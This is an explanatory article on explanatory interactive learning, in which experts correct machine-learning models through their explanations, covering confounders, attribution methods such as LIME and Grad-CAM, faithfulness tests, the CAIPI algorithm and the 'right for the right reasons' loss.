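# Experts correcting machine-learning models through their explanations, and whether this merges human and artificial judgement

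## The correction loop and what "merging" could mean

Explanatory interactive learning (XIL) trains a machine-learning model in rounds. In each round, the model gives a prediction and an explanation for it, a subject expert corrects either or both, and the software retrains the model before it presents the next case. Such models can reach right answers for reasons that no specialist would accept, a known weakness that XIL addresses. Some of its developers describe the method as cooperation between person and machine, which can easily lead to the larger claim that human and artificial judgement merge. Whether that claim is true largely depends on what "merge" means.

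### One round of the loop

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a public collection of 9,963 labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. Its makers gathered the pictures automatically from the photo site Flickr, and many of the horse pictures had a copyright watermark. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers nor the participants of the competition that used these pictures noticed the watermarks for many years.

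Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, trained a standard image-recognition network on five classes from the collection (horse, cat, bird, bus and dog). Only horse pictures carried the watermark. In one round of the loop, the network correctly labels such a picture "horse". The software highlights the pixels that influenced this output, and they lie on the watermark in the lower left corner, away from the animal. The expert leaves the label unchanged and marks the highlighted pixels as irrelevant. The software then retrains the network to discourage it from using those pixels, and presents another photograph with a new prediction and explanation so that the expert can see whether the reason has changed.

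In the experiment, a simulated user supplied the marks, and the researchers compared networks trained with and without them. The corrected network's explanations no longer pointed to the watermark. Its accuracy on the test photographs was 73%, against 78% for the uncorrected network. Because the test photographs come from the same collection, some or all of the drop may come from no longer using the watermark as a shortcut. The corrected network may also have lost something useful, and the two percentages aren't enough to separate these effects.

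### The terms

An explanation here is any output meant to show why a model gave a prediction, such as highlighted pixels, weighted words, a rule, or a written chain of reasoning. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, noted that an ideal explanation would lay out the whole causal chain from input to output, and that no method at the time did so. Most methods instead produce an attribution, which scores each pixel or other part of the input for its influence on the prediction. In the method that Lapuschkin and colleagues used, the pixel scores add up to the model's output for that picture, so each score is one pixel's share of the result.

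A local explanation covers a single prediction, and a global one covers the whole model. Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*, use loan requests as an example. An attribution showing how much job, salary and age counted for one applicant is local, while a set of rules summarising how the model treats all applicants is global. The bright patch on the horse photograph is local, so the expert can learn from it alone only about that photograph.

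An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drives the model's output, and plausible if it looks right to a person. An explanation can be faithful without being plausible. A bright patch on a watermark is an implausible reason for "horse", yet Lapuschkin and colleagues had good evidence that it was faithful for one of their classifiers, an older type called a Fisher vector model. When they cut the watermark out of horse pictures, the classifier's "horse" output weakened significantly. When they pasted a watermark onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the output changed from "car" to "horse". They also tested a deep neural network on the same collection, and it hardly reacted to the missing watermark. Models with similarly high test scores can therefore differ in whether they rely on the watermark.

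The worse combination for the loop is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. For example, it might highlight the horse while the model still uses the watermark, and the expert would approve it. Schramowski and colleagues state that XIL assumes faithful explanations, and that this assumption is still under active research for deep networks.

A confounder is a feature, such as the watermark, that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the question. A model that predicts correctly because of a confounder is right for the wrong reasons. Researchers also call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans had learned to read the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see their face.

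The last term is active learning, in which software picks cases from an unlabelled pool, typically those on which the model is least certain, and a person labels them. The aim is to train a good model with few labels. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) built their version of XIL on active learning. However, a confounder tends to make a model confident, so a procedure that selects by uncertainty may seldom show the expert a watermarked horse.

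### Four outcomes of a check

An expert who checks a model's prediction and its explanation can find either one right or wrong, which gives four outcomes. The counts in the table come from an experiment in *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) and cover 750 test photographs, before anyone corrected the network's explanations. The network classified photographs of people as male or female, and three people recruited at an American university judged, by majority vote, whether the highlighted area was a reasonable basis for the answer. The judges were lay people, and the task needs no specialist knowledge.

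| | Reason acceptable | Reason not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | 306 | 310 |
| Prediction wrong | 33 | 101 |

The network predicted the right label for 616 photographs, but on half of those the highlighted area failed the check, for example because it covered a bicycle instead of the rider. Someone who only compared predictions with labels would have missed these failures.

Teso and Kersting recognise only three of the four outcomes. They hold that if the prediction is wrong, the explanation must also be wrong, and they ask the user only for the correct label. Gao and colleagues disagree, citing a photograph in which the highlighted area covers a man's beard but the prediction is still incorrect. They suggest that the training data may hold too few similar pictures. The disagreement arises partly because an attribution shows where the influential pixels are but not how the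 model used them, so a person can approve of the highlighted area even when the prediction is wrong.

XIL mainly targets right predictions made for the wrong reason, which checking labels cannot reveal. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) generated images of five by five coloured pixels that fell into two classes. In every image of the first class, the four corners had the same colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the second class, neither condition held. A model can therefore use the corners or the top row and give identical answers on every image, so no number of labels from this dataset can show which rule it uses. Each time the researchers trained the network afresh, it learned to use the corners.

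When the model sees a watermarked horse, its prediction and the label are both "horse", so comparing them reveals no error. In ordinary active learning, the expert's answer would make the problem slightly worse by adding another watermarked horse to the training data. A separate test set from the same source does not help either. The problem shows up in data where the confounder no longer goes with the answer. Ross and colleagues put a grey square in a corner of images of handwritten digits, with a shade that depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Their network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in the test, while the same network trained and tested without the squares reached 98% and 96%.

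Outside a laboratory, nobody knows in advance which feature to randomise, so the expert's knowledge matters. Ross and colleagues retell a case from Caruana and colleagues (2015), in which a model meant to prioritise pneumonia patients treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. This pattern was in the records because patients with asthma had received better care and so had done well. The model's predictions would therefore look accurate when checked against those records. A doctor who reads "asthma lowers the risk" knows that the disease itself does not do this, and can guess how the pattern got into the data.

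Accuracy may also barely change when a correction improves a model's explanations. Gao and colleagues retrained their network with 295 corrected highlight maps, and its accuracy rose from 82.1% to 82.9%. The number of photographs with both a right answer and an acceptable reason rose from 306 to 518, while wrong answers with an acceptable reason rose from 33 to 94. The retraining changed the highlighted areas much more than the answers. These results need caution, because the judges rated plausibility, and they rated the same kind of highlight map that the retraining had pushed towards human taste.

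### Where the method comes from

The correction loop is older than its current name. In *Interacting meaningfully with machine learning systems*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009) observed that research had let users tell a learning system little more than whether it was right or wrong. In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) proposed that the program explain how it reached a decision and the user explain where it went wrong. Their program assigned categories to passages of interview-style transcripts. In 2017 Ross and colleagues brought the idea to neural networks with the "right for the right reasons" loss, a training objective that penalises a network for relying on parts of the input that a person has marked as irrelevant. Teso and Kersting named the approach explanatory interactive learning in 2018 and published a conference version in 2019. Schramowski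 and colleagues then applied it to a scientific problem, detecting disease in sugar beet leaves, with plant physiologists judging the network's reasons.

### Three things "merging" can mean

The modest claim is that the expert's knowledge enters the model. In the horse example, a person knows that watermarks have nothing to do with horses, and after retraining, the network behaves more as if that were so. Better-looking explanations are weak evidence of this. Stronger evidence would come from testing the corrected model on data without the confounder, or repeating the Ferrari trick on it. The correction is also only as good as the expert's belief, and Schramowski and colleagues concede that scientific experts do not always know the right reasons.

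A second claim is that experts in turn learn from the model. A model can sometimes detect things that experts can't see. The corrected network for sugar beet, for example, could still recognise infected leaves with no visible symptoms, which look healthy to the human eye in an ordinary colour image. But this doesn't show that experts learned anything from the network. Showing that would require testing them without the model, before and after they had worked with it, and ideally comparing them with colleagues who spent the same hours on the same cases unaided.

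*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) reports a related result that is easy to mistake for this one. In the study, 77 lay participants had thirty minutes to improve a program that sorted messages into hockey and baseball. Forty of them saw explanations and could add, remove or reweight the words the program used, while the other 37 could only label messages. Afterwards, the participants had to predict how such a program would sort new messages, and why. Those who had seen explanations scored 52% higher. They had learned how the program worked, which is useful for correcting it, but the questionnaire did not test what they had learned about hockey.

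The same experiment, which used real people instead of simulated ones, gives some support to the first claim. The programs that participants corrected through words were more accurate than those trained by labels alone, scoring 0.85 against 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when the researchers recomputed the results with every word in the labelled messages available to the program, the label-only group scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. That group had labelled almost four times as many messages.

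The third and most ambitious claim is that a person and a model together reach a better judgement than either reaches alone. Augmentation means that the person performs better with the AI than alone. Synergy, which some papers call complementarity, means that the person with the AI performs better than either does alone. Suppose a radiologist reads 80 of 100 scans correctly, a model reads 90 correctly, and the radiologist with the model's help reads 86 correctly. This is augmentation because the radiologist improves from 80 to 86, but it isn't synergy because the model alone reads 90 correctly.

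Teso and Kersting suggest that a user and a machine could compensate for each other's limits, since the user has limited capacity to maximise predictive power over a whole dataset and the machine has limited ability to handle ambiguities within the data. This is a sensible argument about training. Their experiments measured how well a model performed under simulated corrections and how far 17 students trusted a learning system, but did not measure joint judgement. Testing for synergy requires measuring the person alone, the model alone, and the two together on the same cases.

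Successful correction can make synergy harder to achieve. If an expert's corrections make the model the stronger of the two, the pair must outperform the improved model to show synergy, and an expert who has already passed on everything useful may have nothing left to add. A pair can also show synergy without either learning from the other, provided they make different mistakes and somebody can tell whose answer to take.

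## What the expert is shown, and whether it reflects the model

The bright patch on the horse photograph came from one explanation method among many. Another method might have given the expert a list of weighted words, a rule, or a score for a concept such as "stripes". She can correct only what the format shows her. Her correction is also useful only if the explanation is faithful to the model, and several common methods have done badly in tests of this.

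### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction. It works with any model because it needs only the model's outputs. The software makes copies of the input with some parts missing, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The parts are words in a text or, in a picture, patches of similar pixels, which the software greys out.

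Suppose a model reads radiology notes and gives the probability of pneumonia. (The model and all its numbers are invented.) For the note "portable scan shows lung shadow", its output is 0.90. LIME removes words at random and gets these results:

| Copy | Model's output | Weight of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| portable scan shows lung shadow | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| scan shows lung shadow | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| portable scan shows lung | 0.70 | 0.84 |
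| portable shows lung shadow | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| portable scan | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| lung shadow | 0.40 | 0.12 |

Copies close to the original count for more. The weight of a copy is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls. (The table uses cosine distance and σ = 0.25.) LIME then looks for a starting value and one weight per word that make this total as small as possible:

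Σ (weight of the copy) × (model's output − starting value − weights of the words present)²

Here one solution fits all six copies exactly. The starting value is 0.10, "portable" adds 0.50, "shadow" adds 0.20, "lung" adds 0.10, and the other two words add nothing. A radiologist would accept "shadow" and "lung". "Portable" is a confounder, because hospitals use portable scanners for patients too ill to leave their beds. The radiologist can mark "portable" as irrelevant, and the software can retrain the model on that correction.

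In practice, the method draws thousands of copies and shows only the few words with the largest weights. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. The explanation for one message listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the same classifier was only 57.3% accurate.

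LIME cannot show every reason for a prediction. If a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", greying out patches won't reveal why, since every patch has the tone. LIME's weighted sum can also fit the model poorly when the effect of one word depends on another.

### Gradients, rules and concepts

Computing an input gradient requires access to the network's internals. For each pixel, the gradient measures how fast the score for a class changes with a very small change in that pixel. For a model that computes 3x₁ − 2x₂, the gradient is (3, −2). A photograph has many thousands of pixels, so the result is often too noisy to read.

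Grad-CAM gives a smoother picture. An image network of the usual convolutional type turns a photograph into a stack of coarse maps, each of which responds to some pattern. Grad-CAM takes the maps from the last convolutional layer and gives each map Aₖ a weight, by averaging the gradient of the class score S over the map's Z cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative results to zero:

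heatmap(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

If two maps have weights of 0.8 and −0.2 (again invented), a cell with values of 1 and 2 scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and lights up. A cell with values of 0.5 and 3 scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and stays dark, so the expert never sees evidence against the class. The cells are also large. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) used a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels. Such a grid could locate a hand but not the edges of individual fingers, so an expert could not use the map to point to one finger rather than another.

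Rules describe the whole model. In *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) fitted a decision tree to a model's outputs and extracted 5 to 30 rules from it. One rule, from a hepatitis dataset, predicted death for patients aged 39 to 48 with more than 73 units of alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme in the blood. A doctor can judge such a rule quickly, but the tree only imitates the model, so a bad rule may come from an error in the tree rather than in the model.

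Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept a person has named. In the best-known method, TCAV, the person supplies example pictures of the concept, such as stripes. The software finds the direction inside the network that separates those examples from other pictures, then counts how often a small step in that direction raises the score for a class.

| Explanation | What goes in | What comes out | What the expert can correct |
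|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | One input, and the model's outputs on altered copies | A weight for each word or patch | Mark a word or patch as irrelevant |
| Input gradient | One input, and the inside of the network | A score for each pixel | Mark pixels as irrelevant |
| Grad-CAM | One input, and the last convolutional layer | A coarse heatmap | Mark a region as irrelevant |
| Rules | The model's outputs on many cases | If-then rules for the whole model | Edit a rule, or supply a case it gets wrong |
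| Concept scores | Examples of a named concept, and the inside of the network | The concept's effect on a class | Declare the concept irrelevant |
| Influential examples | One input, and the training data | The training cases that most affected the prediction | Correct a training label |

Among other design principles, Teso and colleagues say such explanations should be faithful, leave out nothing important, and not overwhelm the user. These principles conflict, and no general method meets them all.

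### Why explanations of the same prediction differ

In a slightly different version of the invented model, "lung" and "shadow" together add 0.30, but either word alone adds nothing. The full note still scores 0.90, and a note missing one or both words scores 0.60. A very small LIME run might draw the full note, a copy without "lung", and a copy without both words. The fit must then give 0.30 to "lung" and nothing to "shadow". If the run draws a copy without "shadow" in place of the one without "lung", the weights swap. A radiologist could therefore get two opposite explanations of the same prediction from the same model.

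Repeated runs of LIME give more similar explanations when each run uses thousands of altered copies of the input, and Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this kind of noise. But *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed several sources of uncertainty in LIME that users should take into account.

More sampling does not determine how to divide the 0.30 between the two words, though. SHAP, a popular attribution method, averages each word's contribution over the possible orders of adding the words, and would give 0.15 to each. A method that deletes one word at a time would give 0.30 to each, and both calculations are correct. *GRANITE* (2026) names such interactions as one of two main sources of disagreement between methods. The other is how methods treat features that tend to occur together.

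In practice, attribution methods often give very different results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports an earlier comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median correlation between two methods' rankings of the features was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order. It also argues that disagreement points to a fault only if the two methods are meant to calculate the same quantity. A single method's results can also change with its settings. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) found this in flood detection from radar images, where the attribution changed depending on how the software covered up parts of the image.

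Sometimes explanations differ because the models do. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction, over 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, the two models' lists of the three most important features differed by at least one feature, and in 8.0% they had none in common. Both explanations can be right, because each describes its own model. So a doctor who has approved one model's reasons can't assume the approval applies to another model that gives the same diagnosis.

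### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

If a model is simple enough, researchers can check an explanation against what the model actually used. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words for any one review. Their explanation method, LIME, recovered more than 90% of these words on average. Nobody has a known correct explanation to compare against for a deep network, so the tests there are indirect.

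In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took a trained image network and replaced its learned weights with random ones in 17 steps, starting at the output end. A heatmap that reflects what the network has learned should change as the weights are replaced. Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative gradients, stayed the same no matter how much of the network was scrambled. In another test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, so that there was nothing real to learn, and Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. Its maps looked sensible largely because they traced outlines. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced very similar pictures.

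A method that passes these tests may still be unfaithful in subtler ways, and failing them is less conclusive than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. Guided Backprop passed when the pictures contained several objects but only one determined the label.

Other tests hide part of the image and measure the effect on the output. The Bangla sign language researchers did this with 200 images. Maps from Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, fitted tightly around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps spread over the whole hand and slightly beyond it. When the researchers left only the Grad-CAM++ region visible, the network's confidence fell by 97.4% on average, so it had been using evidence from outside that region. The neater map was less faithful, which is a problem for XIL because an expert would probably prefer it.

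*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, notes that the results of hiding parts of a picture depend on the size of the hidden parts, what fills the gap, and which class's score the researchers follow. Different measures can also conflict, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) discusses. "Sufficiency" checks whether the highlighted features alone preserve the output, and "comprehensiveness" checks whether removing them changes it. If a network can use either of two clues, highlighting one would score well on sufficiency, since that clue is enough, but badly on comprehensiveness, since the other clue remains.

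Comparing heatmaps with expert markings tests whether the heatmaps are plausible, not whether they reflect the model. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) describes a benchmark in which seven heatmap methods all did significantly worse than radiologists on chest X-rays. A faithful heatmap of a flawed model could also miss the diseased area, so this result does not show that the heatmaps were unfaithful.

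Researchers can also alter the model's internals and measure the effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this with 116 internal features of a language model. SHAP's importance scores correlated with the measured size of the effects at only about 0.26 to 0.28, and barely indicated their direction.

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, regard heatmaps as too unreliable for checking what a network has learned, and instead test the network on new data that follow the same rule. In one experiment, they trained networks to tell foxes with triangular heads from cats with round heads, then tested them on bare triangles and circles. Networks trained on 50 labelled pictures scored 59% on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. This kind of test gives an expert nothing to correct, but it does not depend on any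 explanation being faithful.

### Confounders that nobody suspects

Some early results were encouraging. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures, with snow behind every wolf and none behind any husky. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. However, the same students answered twice, and no comparison group took a second look at the pictures without the explanations.

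In the sugar beet study, Schramowski and colleagues inspected their network's heatmaps because its 99% accuracy seemed too high for such a difficult task. The heatmaps highlighted the gel that held the leaf samples, a plainly visible confounder.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations under harder conditions. Using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, they added a confounder (a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background) to the training pictures of a single class. They classed a model as relying on the confounder if adding it to clean pictures from other classes switched the answer to the class that had it in training more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

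The researchers then measured how closely each heatmap resembled an ideal one that marked only the confounder. On their scale, 0.5 to 0.7 means moderate similarity and two unrelated images score close to zero. For tagged hand X-rays, four gradient-based methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so an expert would probably see the tag highlighted. But the maps from normal models, which did not use the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so an expert could easily try to correct a fault that the model did not have. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

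The paper also concludes that heatmaps of untagged X-rays would not alert anyone, but its figures are less clear on this point. For three of the four methods, the maps from faulty and normal models did differ, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the paper's own scale. However, someone inspecting a single model has no normal version to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to measure this and argued that some explanations may be effective even when the user does not know the confounder.

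Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants who had not been warned about confounders gave the faulty model a median of 4 when they saw only its predictions and 3 when they also saw any of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made them more doubtful but did not lead them to reject it. Among participants who had been warned, only those shown concept scores gave it a median as low as 2. Concept scores are of limited help, however, because somebody has to name a concept before TCAV can score it. Radiologists might do better with X-rays than these participants did with dogs, but the study did not test this.

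More recent tools search many cases for suspicious cues, so the expert doesn't have to guess them. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, cut out the sound segments that explain a classifier's decisions, use language models to describe them, and collect the recurring concepts in a short list for a person to review. *UNMASK* (2026) checks the model's predictions instead of reading explanations. Given a textual cue that usually goes with a certain label, the software looks at texts that contain the cue but have a different correct label. If the model predicts the usual label for these texts more often than for texts without the cue, the software then tests the model on altered texts. In both approaches, a specialist may still have to decide whether a cue is legitimate.

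### Which cases the expert sees

A faithful local explanation still covers only one case. People tend to read more into such explanations than they support, and *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports that giving people a more suitable explanation did not reliably correct the misreading. An expert who has checked 20 cases will form an opinion of the whole model from them, and that opinion will depend partly on who or what chose the cases.

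Ribeiro and colleagues proposed SP-LIME, a method that chooses cases whose explanations together cover as many of the model's important features as possible. They had online workers delete unsuitable words from the atheism classifier over three rounds. With cases from SP-LIME, the workers removed 200 words on average, compared with 157 for randomly chosen cases, and the resulting classifiers did better on new web pages.

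XIL often leaves the choice of cases to active learning, which seldom picks those on which the model is confident. Popordanoska and colleagues point out that some of those confident predictions may be wrong. The expert then sees mostly predictions and explanations from areas that the model handles fairly well, and thinks too highly of it. They call this narrative bias. To demonstrate this, they scattered 941 blue points over a plane with 100 red points in 25 small clusters. After 140 rounds of active learning, the queries still focused on the red clusters the model had already learned and missed the rest.

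Their remedy lets the expert choose the cases, with global explanations as a guide. In each round, the software summarises the current model as a set of rules and shows the cases each rule covers. The expert looks for a bad rule and supplies a case it gets wrong. The software then adds this case to the training data and retrains the model.

Simulated supervisors stood in for the expert in the experiments. On the red and blue points, the method's average score over 100 rounds was 0.70 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.47 to 0.55 for the three alternatives in the main comparison. It came first or tied for first on eight of 15 public datasets without planted blind spots, and last on a dataset of German borrowers.

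Popordanoska and colleagues measured narrative bias by subtracting the model's score on the test data from its score on the cases the supervisor saw. On the red and blue points, the cases shown in active learning made the model look better than it was by 0.30 to 0.34. The new method's bias was −0.69, which is less impressive than it looks because the supervisor picks out mistakes on purpose, and the model is bound to score close to zero on them. The researchers take this figure only as a sign that the rules help people find serious errors.

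The rules also limit how good the model can become. Let ρ be the largest share of cases on which any model differs from its own rule summary. Even if the expert corrects the rules until they match those of an ideal model, the real model can differ from the ideal one on up to 2ρ of all cases (10% if ρ is 5%), because each may differ from the shared rules on up to ρ of cases. More detailed rules would reduce ρ but take longer to read, and the researchers suggest using them only occasionally, between rounds of ordinary active learning. Their simulated supervisor found the worst rule about 90% of the time, and results on most of the datasets they checked held up when that rate was only 50% to 80%. They did not test how often a doctor would find the worst rule.

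## How a correction changes the model

When an expert marks part of an explanation as irrelevant, the model changes only after the software turns the mark into something a training procedure can use. The software can add training cases in which the irrelevant part varies while the answer stays the same, or change the training objective to penalize relying on that part. Both approaches have worked in tests with simulated, perfect feedback, but the second can improve the explanations much more than it improves the model.

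### The CAIPI algorithm

In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso and Kersting present the loop as an algorithm called CAIPI, which uses LIME to produce the explanations. The algorithm starts with a small set of labelled cases L, a pool of unlabelled cases U, and a limit of T rounds.

1. Fit a model f to the labelled cases L.
2. Select a case x from the pool U, typically one on which f is uncertain.
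3. Predict its label, ŷ = f(x).
4. Explain the prediction, which gives a weight wⱼ for each component j of the case (a word, say, or a patch of pixels).
5. Show the expert the case, the prediction and the explanation, and collect the right label y and a correction C.
6. Convert C into counterexamples.
7. Add x, with its label y, and the counterexamples to L, and remove x from U.
8. Refit f to the enlarged L. Return to step 2 unless T rounds have passed or the model is good enough.

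The correction in step 5 is a set of components:

C = {j : wⱼ ≠ 0 and the expert considers component j irrelevant}

The expert can therefore only strike things out. A radiologist who notices that the model ignored an important word cannot report it, except by correcting the label if the prediction is also wrong.

CAIPI needs procedures for fitting the model, selecting cases and explaining predictions, but it does not use the model's internal workings, so it can work with decision trees as well as neural networks. Because LIME's results vary from run to run, Teso and Kersting ran it ten times for each case and kept the components that came up most often. In the first few rounds, the explanations can be arbitrarily bad because the model has been trained on so few examples. Teso and Kersting note that these explanations could draw an expert's attention to the wrong things, and they suggest showing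 explanations only after some initial rounds.

### From a correction to counterexamples

For each component the expert struck out, the software makes c copies of the case, where c depends on the application. Each copy has a different value for that component but keeps the label and everything else. The total is c × |C| copies, where |C| is the number of components in C, the set the expert struck out.

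Suppose a model reads the note "portable scan ward seven shows lung shadow" and correctly predicts pneumonia. (This example is invented, like the earlier one about portable scanners.) LIME gives weight to "portable", "seven", "lung" and "shadow". Ward seven is the intensive care ward, so its number is as much a confounder as the portable scanner, and the radiologist strikes out both words. With c = 3, the software adds these six cases, all labelled "pneumonia":

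| Word struck out | New training cases |
|---|---|
| portable | **fixed** scan ward seven shows lung shadow |
| | **upright** scan ward seven shows lung shadow |
| | **repeat** scan ward seven shows lung shadow |
| seven | portable scan ward **two** shows lung shadow |
| | portable scan ward **four** shows lung shadow |
| | portable scan ward **nine** shows lung shadow |

The original note also joins the training data, so the radiologist's two marks have produced seven labelled cases from one.

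This scheme has a gap, though. Every one of the six copies still contains "portable" or "seven", so a model that predicts pneumonia whenever it finds at least one of those words would fit all seven cases perfectly without checking for a shadow. Changing both words in the same copy would close the gap.

The effect of a correction also depends on the replacement value. Teso and Kersting allow a random value, an alternative value, or the value from another training case of the same class. The last option does little if most of the class shares the confounder, because the software may well replace "portable" with the same word.

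The method also depends heavily on the expert being right. If the radiologist had struck out "shadow" by mistake, the software would have added three notes without that word, all labelled "pneumonia". Teso and Kersting suggest giving counterexamples less weight in training when corrections may be unreliable, as they might be with non-experts.

### Why counterexamples reduce a weight

The effect is easiest to follow in a linear classifier with two features, only the first of which is relevant. The classifier computes a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and predicts the positive class if the score is above zero. A support vector machine (SVM) chooses the weights with the smallest w₁² + w₂² that give every positive training case a score of at least 1 and every negative one a score of at most −1.

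Suppose an SVM is trained on one positive case at (1, 1) and one negative case at (−1, −1). The two features have the same value in each case, so the data don't favour either feature and the SVM weights them equally. The table shows how the model changes as we add counterexamples to the positive case, each with a new value for the second feature.

| Positive training cases | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
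| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1) | 1.0 | 0 |

In the last row, (1, 1) and (1, −1) both score exactly 1, so w₁ + w₂ + b = w₁ − w₂ + b, and w₂ must be zero. Schramowski and colleagues give the general form of this argument. Only cases that lie exactly on the margin, with a score of 1 or −1, influence an SVM. Two counterexamples made from the same case differ only in the irrelevant feature, so if both are on the margin with the same score, that feature contributes nothing to the score. Counterexamples tend to reduce the irrelevant weight but do not always remove it completely. In the middle row, the copy at (1, 0) differs too little from the original to remove the weight, and w₂ falls only from 0.5 to 0.4.

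The type of model also matters. Teso and Kersting ran CAIPI on the small coloured images described earlier, where a rule based on the corners and a rule based on the top row give identical answers. A simulated user corrected the model's explanations to match one of the two rules. The corrections had little effect on an ordinary SVM, which tends to spread small weights over many features, but a clear effect on a variant that sets most weights to zero. Without corrections, this variant leaned towards the top-row rule. Corrections favouring the corner rule moved it towards the corners, and corrections favouring the top-row rule made it learn that rule faster. A correction can steer a model towards a rule only if that kind of model can learn the rule cleanly.

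### The "right for the right reasons" loss

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly it is doing. Ross and colleagues put the expert's correction into this number:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term trains the network to give right answers. It is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Here yₙₖ is 1 if case n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives that class.

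The second term, for right reasons, penalizes the model for relying on features the expert has marked as irrelevant. A records these marks, where Aₙ_d is 1 if feature d is marked as irrelevant to case n and 0 if it is not. The derivative is the input gradient of the log probabilities. Multiplying it by A limits the penalty to marked features, so the term is zero if the expert marks nothing. Squaring makes the penalty positive whether the output rises or falls.

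The third term penalizes large parameters θ, as is already common when training neural networks. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

Ross and colleagues chose not to reward large gradients on relevant features, because a good model often has small gradients on them when a case is far from the boundary between classes, and because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be.

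Consider a classifier with two features, x₁ for a lung shadow and x₂ for a portable scanner, both present (1) in a pneumonia case. It gives pneumonia the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)). With two classes, the derivative in the second term works out as w_d(1 − 2p). The expert has marked x₂, so the penalty for this case is λ₁(w₂(1 − 2p))². With λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.0001, two possible models compare as follows:

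| | Relies mostly on the scanner (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2) | Relies on the shadow (w₁ = 3, w₂ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of pneumonia | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Right answers | 0.0486 | 0.0486 |
| Right reasons | 0.3277 | 0 |
| Weight penalty | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |
| Total loss | 0.3768 | 0.0495 |

The two models give the same answer with the same confidence, so the first term is equal for both. The weight penalty alone would slightly favour the model that relies on the scanner, and only the expert's mark reverses this.

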